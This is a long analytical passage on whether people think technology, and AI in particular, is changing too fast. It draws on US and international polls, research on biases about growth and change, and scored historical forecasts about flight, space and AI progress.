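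Agreement was highest in 1979, two years before the IBM PC went on sale. It fell by about a third by 1997, reached a low in 2004 and then returned to around half. These changes don't obviously match anything in the history of technology, and some of them probably come from the surveys themselves. The biggest rise between two surveys, from 33% to 44%, came when the question moved to the General Social Survey, which interviewed most people face to face, and the share who strongly agreed doubled from 5% to 10%.

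The results also vary sharply within the General Social Survey. Agreement fell by nine points from 2010 to 2012, then rose by ten by 2014. With samples of this size, chance alone should rarely produce a change of more than four or five points. It is hard to think of a development in science that would explain both changes. The order of the questions or the choice of respondents may have affected the results more than anyone noticed.

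NCSES reports a rise from an average of 41% in 1995–2012 to 50% in 2014–2022, but the earlier average includes surveys by other organisations. In the General Social Survey alone, the average for 2006–2012 was already 46%, so the increase is four points instead of nine.

### The fall to 29%

NORC interprets its 2025 result to mean that Americans have become more comfortable with the pace of science. It compares its 29% with 41% in 1998 but leaves out later results, the last of which was 47% in 2022. The 1998 date may also be a misprint for 1988. The General Social Survey's *scichng* page lists a similar question under 1988, worded as "one trouble with science" and with only "agree" or "disagree" as possible answers.

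An 18-point fall in three years would be remarkable, especially in the three years after ChatGPT came out, but the survey method also changed. In 2022 the General Social Survey let people answer in person, by phone or on the web, while 94% of NORC's respondents in 2025 answered on the web. The General Social Survey warns users that apparent changes since 2021 may come from its new methods.

People tend to agree more readily with a statement when an interviewer reads it to them than when they see it on a screen. This could partly explain why agreement fell for all three statements that NORC repeated, including one that scientists pry into things they should leave alone (from 33% to 27%) and one that the government should fund research without immediate benefits (from 88% in 2022 to 77%). NORC interprets the declines separately, as more trust in scientists, more comfort with change and less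 patience with basic research.

Pew Research Center's *A third of Americans say developments in science are changing our way* (2023) reports that about a third of Americans chose "too quickly", much closer to NORC's 29% than to the 47% that the General Social Survey had found a year earlier. The wording differs, so this doesn't settle the matter, but much of the fall since 2022 could easily be an effect of method.

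### Agreement and measured progress

People complained least when productivity grew fastest, which suggests they were not reacting to the measured pace of technical progress. Agreement averaged about 44% in the surveys from 1979 to 1992, 37% from 1995 to 2004 and 47% from 2006 to 2014. By Gordon's figures, TFP grew by 0.57%, 1.03% and 0.40% a year over roughly the same periods.

The evidence for this reversed pattern is weak because it covers only three periods, and the rise after 2004 coincides with the change of survey. Most of the earlier fall came between 1979 and 1990, while productivity was still growing slowly. The data support only the weaker conclusion that agreement does not follow productivity. It does not follow diffusion either. From 1995 to 2001, internet use grew past about 40% of the population, but agreement never rose above 41%.

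The state of the economy may affect the answers. Inflation was above 11% in 1979, and unemployment was close to 10% in 1983 and 2010, when 49% and 51% of people agreed. But about half of Americans still agreed in 2016 and 2018, when unemployment was below 5%.

Differences between people are larger than most of the changes over time. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2020) breaks down the answers from 2018. Among people who did badly on a short test of scientific facts, 61% agreed that science makes life change too fast, compared with 36% of those who did well. Among people whose education ended with high school, 59% agreed, compared with 36% of those with a bachelor's degree. These people all live in the same country and see much the same new products, so their answers must depend partly on how well equipped they are to cope with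 change. Less educated people also tend to agree more with survey statements of any kind, which probably exaggerates the gap.

Age made almost no difference. Between 46% and 52% of every age group agreed, from 18–24 to 65 and over. The groups were small, with 94 people in the youngest, but a strong tendency for older people to find change too fast should have shown up.

### Edelman and Ipsos

International surveys give higher figures. In the public relations firm Edelman's annual survey of trust, 51% of respondents thought innovation was happening too quickly (Edelman 2015). In Edelman's *Trust in Technology* (2020), 61% said the pace of change in technology was too fast. The two figures look like a ten-point rise in five years.

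The two Edelman figures come from different groups of people answering about different things. Richard Edelman, the firm's chief executive, explains in *The Path Toward Trusted Innovation* (2015) that the earlier figure is for "informed publics" and concerns change by business and industry. The firm defines informed publics as graduates aged 25 to 64 who have household incomes in the top quarter for their age and country and follow the news closely. The later figure covers the general population. If less educated people elsewhere are also more likely to find change too fast, as they are in the United States, surveying the general population would have raised the figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

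In the survey behind the 61%, people answered on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as "too fast", so a six, just above the middle, counted the same as a nine. Loyola University Chicago (2015) gives the remaining answers for 2015, which the press release left out. In the well-off, educated group, 19% found the pace about right and 28% found it too slow.

The highest figure comes from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 52,189 adults between February and April 2024. *Reacting to Change* (2024) reports that 85% of people across 50 countries and 75% of Americans agreed that the world today is changing too fast. But the statement doesn't mention technology, and people may have been thinking of prices, wars, migration or morals.

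Ipsos (2024) treats the feeling as a constant of public opinion, writing that "the world is always changing too fast". If that is right, the share of people who agree is weak evidence of whether the pace has risen. Once 85% agree, the share also has hardly any room to rise, like scores on a saturated AI benchmark.

People can think technology moves too fast without disliking it. In Edelman's 2020 survey, technology was still the most trusted industry, at 75%. In the Ipsos survey, 71% thought that only modern technology could solve future problems. Many people seem to object to how change happens. In 2015, 55% told Edelman that businesses did not test new developments enough. People who hold that view are comparing the speed of technology with the speed of testing, so they would worry more if testing slowed down while technology kept the same pace.

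Both firms also make claims about acceleration that their polls don't support. Richard Edelman wrote in 2015 that the pace of change "has never been faster than it is today". Ipsos wrote in 2024 that technology was moving much faster than ten years earlier. Neither says how it measured the pace, and a large majority could just as well say "too fast" if change were slowing down.

### Polls on AI in 2026

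Questions about AI are less vague because they name a technology. Four American polls from 2026 asked whether AI was advancing or developing too fast.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) dates from February. YouGov ran two polls for The Economist, in early May and around the end of the month, with similar but not identical questions. The Associated Press and NORC ran the most recent poll, of 2,140 adults, in September. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises it. The table's figure for "about right" comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

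| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63 | 19 | 2 |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71 | – | 2 |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65 | 22 | 1 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64 | 27 | 8 |

Except for YouGov's 71%, the shares of people who said "too fast" are nearly identical, although AI models improved a great deal between February and September. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because 16% of people in Pew's poll were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, "too fast" falls from 75% in Pew's poll to about 65% in AP-NORC's. But a "not sure" option may mostly attract people who would otherwise say "about right", so this drop isn't good evidence that people became more relaxed. The headline figures aren't good evidence of a trend either.

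People's views on the pace of AI depend on politics as well as technology. In YouGov's June figures, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing "too quickly". In September the figures were 76% and 54%, according to Labow. Comparing two pollsters is risky, but a widening gap would make sense, because President Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down and Republican voters may have followed him.

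Most people who say "too fast" don't want to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that Americans want to slow it down but very few want to end it, partly because they think the country has to compete with China. The choice of options also affects the results. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development. This is not surprising, since those were the only two options and one of them was called "careful".

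Wording makes a large difference even within one country over a short period:

| What Americans judged | Date | "Too fast" or "too quickly" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The world today | February–April 2024 | 75 |
| AI | February 2026 | 63 |
| Science's effect on our way of life, mixed survey methods | 2022 | 47 |
| Developments in science | November 2023 | about 33 |
| Science's effect on our way of life, mostly on the web | September 2025 | 29 |

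NORC's 29% for science and Pew's 63% for AI come from surveys only five months apart. Evidently, either most Americans don't think of AI when they hear "science", or they object to AI for reasons that don't apply to the rest of science. Either way, the long series on science doesn't measure opinion about AI.

### Surprise at the pace of AI

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. The opening summary of TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* puts the 51% next to YouGov's 71% as if both came from one poll, but the article itself credits the 51% to Quinnipiac.

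People who were surprised by AI's speed outnumbered those surprised by its slowness by more than six to one. If expectations had been about right on average, the two groups should have been closer in size. This suggests that many Americans had expected too little of AI, though they could have done so even if its progress was steady.

The question's weakness is that it relies on people's memory of what they expected, which nobody wrote down. People often remember their predictions as closer to the outcome than they were, so some who were surprised would say "as expected". Worry may instead lead people to say "faster". Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% to 45%) and to be very concerned about AI (44% to 32%), so for some people the answer may be another way of expressing concern. Age made little difference here either, with 54% of both Generation Z and baby boomers choosing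 "faster".

### Exponential growth bias

Steady progress might surprise people because of exponential growth bias, which psychologists have tested well. It is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, usually by treating the growth as closer to a straight line than it is.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments on how people estimate exponential growth. In one task, participants saw a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and estimated its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

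Later studies found the same error in many settings. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that it occurs even among people with advanced mathematical education, and that many non-experts overrate their ability to estimate exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of cases on each of five days in March 2020, shortly afterwards. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

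Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which between 83% and 91% of the participants estimating case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. They did better when the researchers described the growth by its doubling time instead of its daily percentage, which is a reason to prefer doubling times in reports about AI.

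Suppose the length of task that an AI model can complete rises from one hour to two hours in four months. Someone who expects another hour every four months would forecast seven hours after two years. If the length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 64 hours. Someone who always expects the next gain to equal the last one will find every gain twice as large as expected. They would tell pollsters every year that AI is moving faster than expected, although its percentage growth rate never changes. They might also say that AI is speeding up, which is true in hours per year but not in percentages.

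So the bias would lead people to expect too little change and then to be surprised by it. It applies fairly directly to technology, because many technologies improve exponentially for decades, and *Intuition and exponential growth* lists the adoption of new technologies among the processes that can grow this way for a time. But participants in the experiments are told, or can see, that the growth is exponential. Few members of the public have seen a data series for AI, so their surprise in the Quinnipiac poll may have had nothing to do with extrapolating numbers. They may simply not have been paying attention until chatbots appeared on their phones.

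A straight-line forecast can also be more accurate than an exponential one. Cegłowski's imaginary engineer extended the exponential rise in airliner speeds and predicted about 20,000 km/h for 2014. A straight line through the speeds of the 1920s and the late 1950s gives roughly 2,400 km/h, which is more than twice the real figure but far closer to it. Straight-line extrapolation counts as a bias in laboratory experiments, where the growth is sure to continue, but in the real world it can crudely allow for growth that levels off in an S-curve.

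### Technology older than oneself

In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) examined attitudes to technology itself in four studies of 2,454 adults in total, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, participants read about an unfamiliar technology, and the researchers varied how old they said it was. People rated it more favourably if they believed it was invented before they were born. The other three studies asked about real technologies and found that a person's age when something was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. The effect depended on how much a person generally preferred the status quo.

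The first study is the most convincing, because only the stated age of the technology differed between the groups. In the others, people who grew up with television or smartphones differ from older people in many ways, any of which could affect what they think of the invention. Online workers are also not representative of the public, though it is unclear why that would create the effect.

This preference could affect whether people think change is too fast. If people take the technology of their childhood as normal, anything later seems like an intrusion, however slowly it arrives. Each generation would then complain about the pace of change, as Ipsos says people always do. The preference has no obvious effect on estimates of how fast a technology is improving.

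The American answers about science hardly vary with age, although older people have lived through more inventions and might be expected to complain more. A possible reason is that the newest technologies are new to every adult. ChatGPT came out when today's 22-year-olds were about 18, so nobody who answers these polls grew up with it. For AI, poll results differ on which age group worries more. People under 45 were more likely than older people to tell YouGov that the pace was about right (28% to 18%), but in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times. Pollsters won't be able to test this explanation properly until the 2040s, when they can interview adults who can't remember a world without chatbots.

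### Misjudging past and future change

Other experiments concern change in people and bear on technology only by analogy. In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how public opinion had shifted on contested issues such as abortion, gun control and race, and compared the answers with old polls. Across about fifty questions, participants overestimated the change more often than they underestimated it. They typically knew roughly what people think today but imagined the past as more conservative than it was.

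*The accuracy of gist* re-examines these data and two similar studies to test the more charitable interpretation that people have a reasonable general sense of what has changed, even though they can't give exact percentages. Both interpretations can be true, because someone can know that attitudes have become more liberal and still overestimate the change.

If people make the same mistake about technology, they will overestimate how much it has changed, because they imagine the past as more primitive than it was. Many would probably be surprised to learn that a steam-powered airship flew in 1852, or that the speed record for aircraft with air-breathing engines dates from 1976. But the error may be smaller for technology, because anyone can look at an old car or telephone, while old opinions survive mainly in archives.

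In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Mastroianni warns that mistaken beliefs about change can become self-fulfilling, because people copy what they think others increasingly do. This could happen with technology too. A manager who wrongly believes that every competitor is adopting AI may rush to adopt it, which would help make the belief true.

A related finding, the end-of-history illusion, concerns people's predictions of how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, since both describe the same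 decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

Questions about spending gave a similar result. People would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years before. However, the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed, as people exaggerate changes in public opinion. Comparing predictions with memories can't by itself show which is wrong.

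In *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, Luke and Westberg (2022) extend the idea to politics and argue that people who expect their own views to stay the same may become more polarised. Extending it to technology is a bigger step, because predicting your own tastes is different from predicting what engineers will build. If the analogy holds, people would underestimate future change. Combined with an exaggerated view of past change, this would make them feel that technology has changed enormously and is about to settle down.

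### The felt speed of time

Many people say the years go by faster as they get older. In a 2010 paper, William Friedman and Steve Janssen asked adults of widely different ages how quickly recent periods of their lives had passed. Most people of all ages said time was passing fast. Age made little difference for the last week, month or year, but older people were somewhat more likely to say the last ten years had passed quickly. People who felt short of time also tended to feel it was passing quickly.

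This is about time, not technology, and it could bias judgements of pace in either direction. If ten notable inventions appeared in ten years that felt like eight, they would seem to arrive at 1.25 a year instead of one, so change would feel about 25% faster. But people often remember a period with many new experiences as long, so a decade full of striking inventions would feel longer and its changes more spread out. The effect of age is small anyway, which fits the American surveys, where answers differed little by age.

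### Rosa's social acceleration

In *Social Acceleration* (published in German in 2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that modern life really is speeding up, which would explain why people feel it is without assuming they are mistaken. He describes three connected changes. Machines make transport, communication and production faster. Jobs, families and customs change more often, so experience goes out of date sooner. People also try to fit more activities into each day.

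Rosa's theory is largely an attempt to explain why so many people feel they have less free time when faster machines should give them more. He argues that the amount people do grows faster than the speed at which they do it. If an email takes a quarter of the time of a letter, but someone writes eight times as many, correspondence takes up twice as much of the day. People who feel rushed then look for technology to save them time, which starts the cycle again. Economic competition keeps the cycle going, because a firm or worker that doesn't speed up falls behind.

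Rosa's account would explain why half of Americans said life was changing too fast in the 2010s, when productivity was growing slowly. Email and smartphones can fill a day with interruptions without raising output per hour. His theory is also a reason to take answers about "the world" seriously, since he thinks people are reacting to more than new technology.

Rosa's claim that the pace of life is accelerating is harder to test than the psychologists' claims. Time diaries offer one check. Using them, the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found in 2007 that American men had gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women four to eight. That is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that everyone is busier. Rosa could answer that an hour of leisure now contains more messages, programmes and half-finished activities than it did in 1965, and that diaries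 rarely record these. He may be right, but to test this, someone would have to count such activities in the same way for several decades, much as officials measured airspeed.

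## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Written forecasts show what people expected at the time, whereas answers to pollsters rely on memory. To start with flight, the most quoted forecasts from just before 1903 greatly underestimated progress, and those from around 1969 greatly overestimated it.

### Before the Wright Flyer

On 7 October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River just after launch. Two days later the New York Times published an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), from the aviation enthusiasts' association EAA, recounts its reasoning. The editorial supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might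 need one to ten million years to build a machine that really flies. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

The estimate reads partly as a joke at Langley's expense, and it rests only on a loose analogy with evolution. The editorial writer was wrong about aviation but right about Langley's machine. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that the machine was a fiasco and barely flew even after Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later.

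Wilbur Wright's own forecast is more interesting because few people alive knew more about the subject. In the summer of 1901 the brothers broke the distance record for gliding, but their glider produced too little lift. Wilbur later wrote that he had predicted then that people would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime", according to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he said he had told Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. The two versions agree fairly well, since Wilbur was 34 in 1901. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time printed that version as Wilbur's actual words, but 50 years is much better attested.

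Even a forecast of 50 years was 25 times too long. The brothers correctly suspected that the formula they used for lift contained a wrong number. Engineers generally set one constant in it at 0.005, but the Wrights' later measurements gave about 0.0033, so the accepted value overstated lift by half. They built a wind tunnel that autumn, tested small model wings in it, and had a glider that worked well by the following year. Wilbur had expected the problem to take decades, but it took months to fix, and a longer record of past gliding distances would not have corrected his forecast.

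Some forecasts of flight made before 1903 were too optimistic. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley was "perfectly confident" that people would soon travel with their families and goods by air, more safely than by water and at 20 to 100 miles per hour. He was right about the speeds, but the first powered aeroplane flew only 94 years later, and safe family travel took longer still. In 1850 the balloonist John Wise promised that the next generation would travel anywhere in the world by balloon at 100 miles per hour. Other forecasts were too pessimistic. In May 1782 the astronomer Joseph de Lalande declared it entirely impossible for a man to rise into the air and float there, but two Frenchmen did so in a balloon 18 months later.

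### After the Moon landing

In September 1969 a group chaired by the US Vice President recommended what NASA should do after Apollo. The *Report of the Space Task Group, 1969* concludes that NASA could land people on Mars "within 15 years". NASA had outlined a mission for 1981, but nobody has landed on Mars yet. The group also considered bases for 50 to 100 people in Earth orbit, a station orbiting the Moon and reusable nuclear rockets.

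The group made its dates depend on funding, although they are often cited as a failed forecast. Under its most ambitious realistic option, NASA's budget would rise from $4 billion to $8–10 billion in 1980, and a Mars mission would launch in the mid-1980s. A slower option put the launch in 1986 and still needed nearly $8 billion a year in the early 1980s. The group warned that at $2–3 billion a year, crewed flight would have to stop once the Apollo hardware ran out.

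The low-budget case was the closest. NASA received about $3.2 billion in 1975, which was a little over $2 billion in 1969 prices. No American flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981, although NASA was developing the Space Shuttle during those years. The group described the consequences of a small budget fairly well, but nobody tested its claim about what engineers could do with a large one. Quoting only the "15 years" therefore slightly misstates the group's forecast.

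In 1964 a journalist asked a Vienna travel agency to book a flight to the Moon, and Pan Am accepted the reservation. The airline opened a "First Moon Flights" Club in 1968, issued around 93,000 memberships by 1971, and planned to start flights in 2000, according to Humanities' *Long Before SpaceX, Pan Am Was Booking Flights to the Moon* (2022). Many people called the programme a publicity stunt, but Pan Am's representatives insisted well into the 1980s that it was genuine. Membership was free, so the number of members is evidence of enthusiasm but little evidence of what people expected.

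According to *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020), supporters of spaceflight could still reasonably hope in 1984 for crewed trips beyond low Earth orbit in the 1990s, since the Shuttle was flying and President Reagan backed a space station. The next such trip was Artemis II in 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley: families travel by air | 1809 | Soon | More than a century later |
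| Wilbur Wright: human flight | 1901 | Not for 50 years | 1903 |
| New York Times: a working flying machine | 1903 | 1–10 million years | 69 days later |
| Pan Am: passenger flights to the Moon | 1968 | 2000 | Not yet |
| Space Task Group: people on Mars | 1969 | 1981–86, with enough money | Not yet |

Most of these forecasts fit the simple explanation that people project their recent experience into the future. In 1903 they had just watched an expensive failure, and in 1969 they had watched NASA go from its first crewed flight to the Moon in about eight years. Cayley's forecast fits less well, since nobody had flown a useful winged aircraft by 1809. He was writing about his own invention, which may be enough to explain his forecast.

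Neil Armstrong told Congress on 16 September 1969 that people predict too much for the next year and "far too little for the next ten", according to the Congressional Record's *Joint Meeting of the Two Houses of Congress* (1969). The idea was already a maxim when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a version of it in 1965. It soon proved wrong for crewed spaceflight. At the same session, Armstrong's crewmate Michael Collins looked forward to hearing someone step onto Mars in the "not-too-distant future", but nobody had reached Mars ten or even fifty years later.

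### Why famous mistakes are a poor sample

The New York Times editorial is famous because it was wrong. Suppose people make 1,000 forecasts about a technology that eventually works, and 900 are roughly right, 50 are far too pessimistic and 50 are far too optimistic. If later writers quote half of the pessimistic forecasts, which now look foolish, a tenth of the optimistic ones and one in a hundred of the rest, they will quote 25 pessimistic forecasts, five optimistic ones and nine that were roughly right. Nearly two-thirds of the quoted forecasts will be far too pessimistic, compared with 5% of all the forecasts people made.

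The bias reverses for technologies that disappoint. Writers on failed futures collect predictions of flying cars and Moon hotels, but hardly anyone quotes the people who correctly said in 1969 that nobody would be on Mars by 1985. As a result, anyone who wants to argue that forecasters are always too timid, or always too bold, can find a collection of examples to support the claim.

The flight examples in the table have the same selection bias. They show that people can err badly in both directions about a single field, but not how often they do. To measure the frequency, someone has to choose forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then score all of them.

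### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. A complete list like this is useful because nobody can leave out the failed forecasts afterwards. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight reviewers to rate every item. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, meaning the innovation had arrived by 2000. A review of this work by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, puts the figure at about 45%.

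That is a poor result for forecasts described as "very likely". If that meant an 80% probability, about 80 of the 100 innovations should have appeared. But Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, many of the items were ambiguous, and nobody knows how well a less eminent forecaster would have done.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, compared with less than half in each of the other fields, which included transport, health, materials and defence. Albright thinks forecasters should look for technologies in which falling costs attract more users and inventors, who then push costs down further. Computing was the clearest example in 1967, two years after Gordon Moore proposed Moore's law.

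Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, notes that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Some forecasts failed for reasons that had nothing to do with engineering. Kay notes that automated grocery shops were technically feasible by 1998, but people didn't want them.

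Electronics was both the field where forecasters did best and the one where they expected too little. This is possible because reviewers scored forecasts by whether something had happened by 2000, not by when. A technology that arrived in 1975 counts the same as one that arrived in 1999, so a forecast can be much too cautious and still score as a success.

A list of expected inventions also can't include the ones nobody expected, so every miss on Kahn and Wiener's list is a case of expecting too much. A low hit rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people overestimate change in general.

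### Forecasts of change and of no change

A fairer test of whether forecasters expect too much or too little change includes people who predicted that things would stay as they were. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of change did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions that the status quo would continue. A general tendency to expect too much or too little change should have made one group less accurate than the other, so on this evidence the errors roughly balanced.

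Wise also found that forecasts about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than forecasts about the technology itself. In an extreme example, Victor Hugo wrote in 1864 that balloon flight would abolish frontiers and make armies vanish. People did learn to fly wherever they liked, but armies were among the first to buy aircraft.

Studies of particular fields also find errors in both directions. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed American forecasts about manufacturing since 1950. Forecasters had expected too much from systems for integrating factories in the 1980s and far too little from the internet in the 1990s. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but names mobile phones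 and computers as exceptions. The usual example of a forecast that was too low is one that McKinsey consultants made for the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s. They reportedly expected about 900,000 mobile phones in the United States by 2000, when there were actually more than 100 million.

The evidence suggests that forecasters tended to expect too much, too soon from transport, space, materials and medicine, and too little from computing and communications. This roughly fits the measured rates of improvement, which are slow for most technologies and fast for computing. People seem to have expected something in between for both.

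### Kurzweil's scores

How accurate Ray Kurzweil's predictions appear depends heavily on who grades them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him an accuracy rate of 86%.

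Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and gave them to volunteers, who rated each from true to false. About 42% of their ratings were true or weakly true. Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false. The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions separately and put their accuracy at 7%.

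| Forecasts | Number | Judge | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | 100 | Panel of eight | About 45% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | Kurzweil | 86% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 172 | Volunteers | About 42% |

The gap between 86% and 42% comes almost entirely from how the predictions were judged, since the book and the year are the same. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition existed in 2009 and some people dictated with it, but most people still typed, so a marker could give the prediction some credit or call it false, depending on how strict they were.

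The drop in Kurzweil's accuracy from 2009 to 2019 matters more for forecasting, because Stuart Armstrong used a similar method both times. Kurzweil's forecasts were much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. His usual error was to expect things too early, so Neil Armstrong's maxim to Congress doesn't hold for him either.

### Karnofsky and Luu

Holden Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve any trust. As he explains in *the track record of futurists seems fine*, he looked for people from the past who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought carefully, and were not famous only for being right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their non-fiction predictions.

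Arb's researchers collected several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They judged whether each had come true and rated how hard it had been to make. The easiest predictions repeated what was generally known at the time, those in the middle extended an existing trend, and the hardest weren't based on any trend. Rating difficulty improves on using the hit rate alone, which rewards obvious predictions. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, says the results were not great "but weren't terrible either". The writers were right close to half the time, and Heinlein was clearly the worst.

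Karnofsky finds this encouraging because the three writers' predictions did tolerably well over several decades, though they were not trying especially hard. People who forecast AI today often train themselves in forecasting, state probabilities and publish their reasoning, so their predictions should be somewhat informative.

Luu drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2022 from a sample of Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, most of whom did very badly. He found that the accurate forecasters he examined knew their subject in detail, while the inaccurate ones tended to reason from one big idea or a smooth curve. He worries that many current forecasts about the distant future rely on similar reasoning to the inaccurate ones, even when they come with careful probabilities.

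Both samples have weaknesses. Clarke is well known partly because he proposed communications satellites in 1945, so Karnofsky did not entirely avoid picking people who had been right. Luu's futurists made their living from striking claims, which selects poorly for accuracy. Wise's results also count somewhat against Luu, because accuracy in Wise's data was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the forecast.

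Karnofsky's extra effort may not help much either. Kahn and Wiener had five years of think-tank work behind their book and scored about as well as the novelists. The records do support a limited version of Karnofsky's view, since a forecaster who is right nearly half the time about specific, difficult events decades ahead has some ability to predict. But that accuracy is a weak basis for a plan that depends on any one of those events, and a weaker one for a plan that depends on when the event happens.

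### Forecasts about AI

Like the forecasts about Mars, early AI forecasts were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and more than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts predicted similar dates.

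In the 2020s, forecasts of performance on specific tests have erred the other way, predicting too little progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the following June. The best score on a set of competition mathematics problems was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a measure of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

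The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, found the same tendency to underestimate progress on a larger scale. In 2022 it asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, about three benchmarks and about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that experts on a newer panel also appeared to be underestimating progress on benchmarks.

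These forecasts are better evidence than any list of famous mistakes, because the institute chose the forecasters in advance and they gave probabilities. But there are only four questions, and they aren't independent, because the same burst of progress in language models decided them all. Similarly, work with one wind tunnel overturned Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away. Exponential growth bias may partly explain the underestimates, but the experts knew the trends best and still expected too little progress.

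Forecasts about the effects of AI have been less cautious. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Radiologists are still in demand. This fits Wise's finding that people predict the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself, but one famous mistake is weak evidence of how often AI researchers make such mistakes.

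*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is one of the few aggressive forecasts with enough numbers to grade. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. The writers compared their figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later estimate was nearer 75%. At 65%, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

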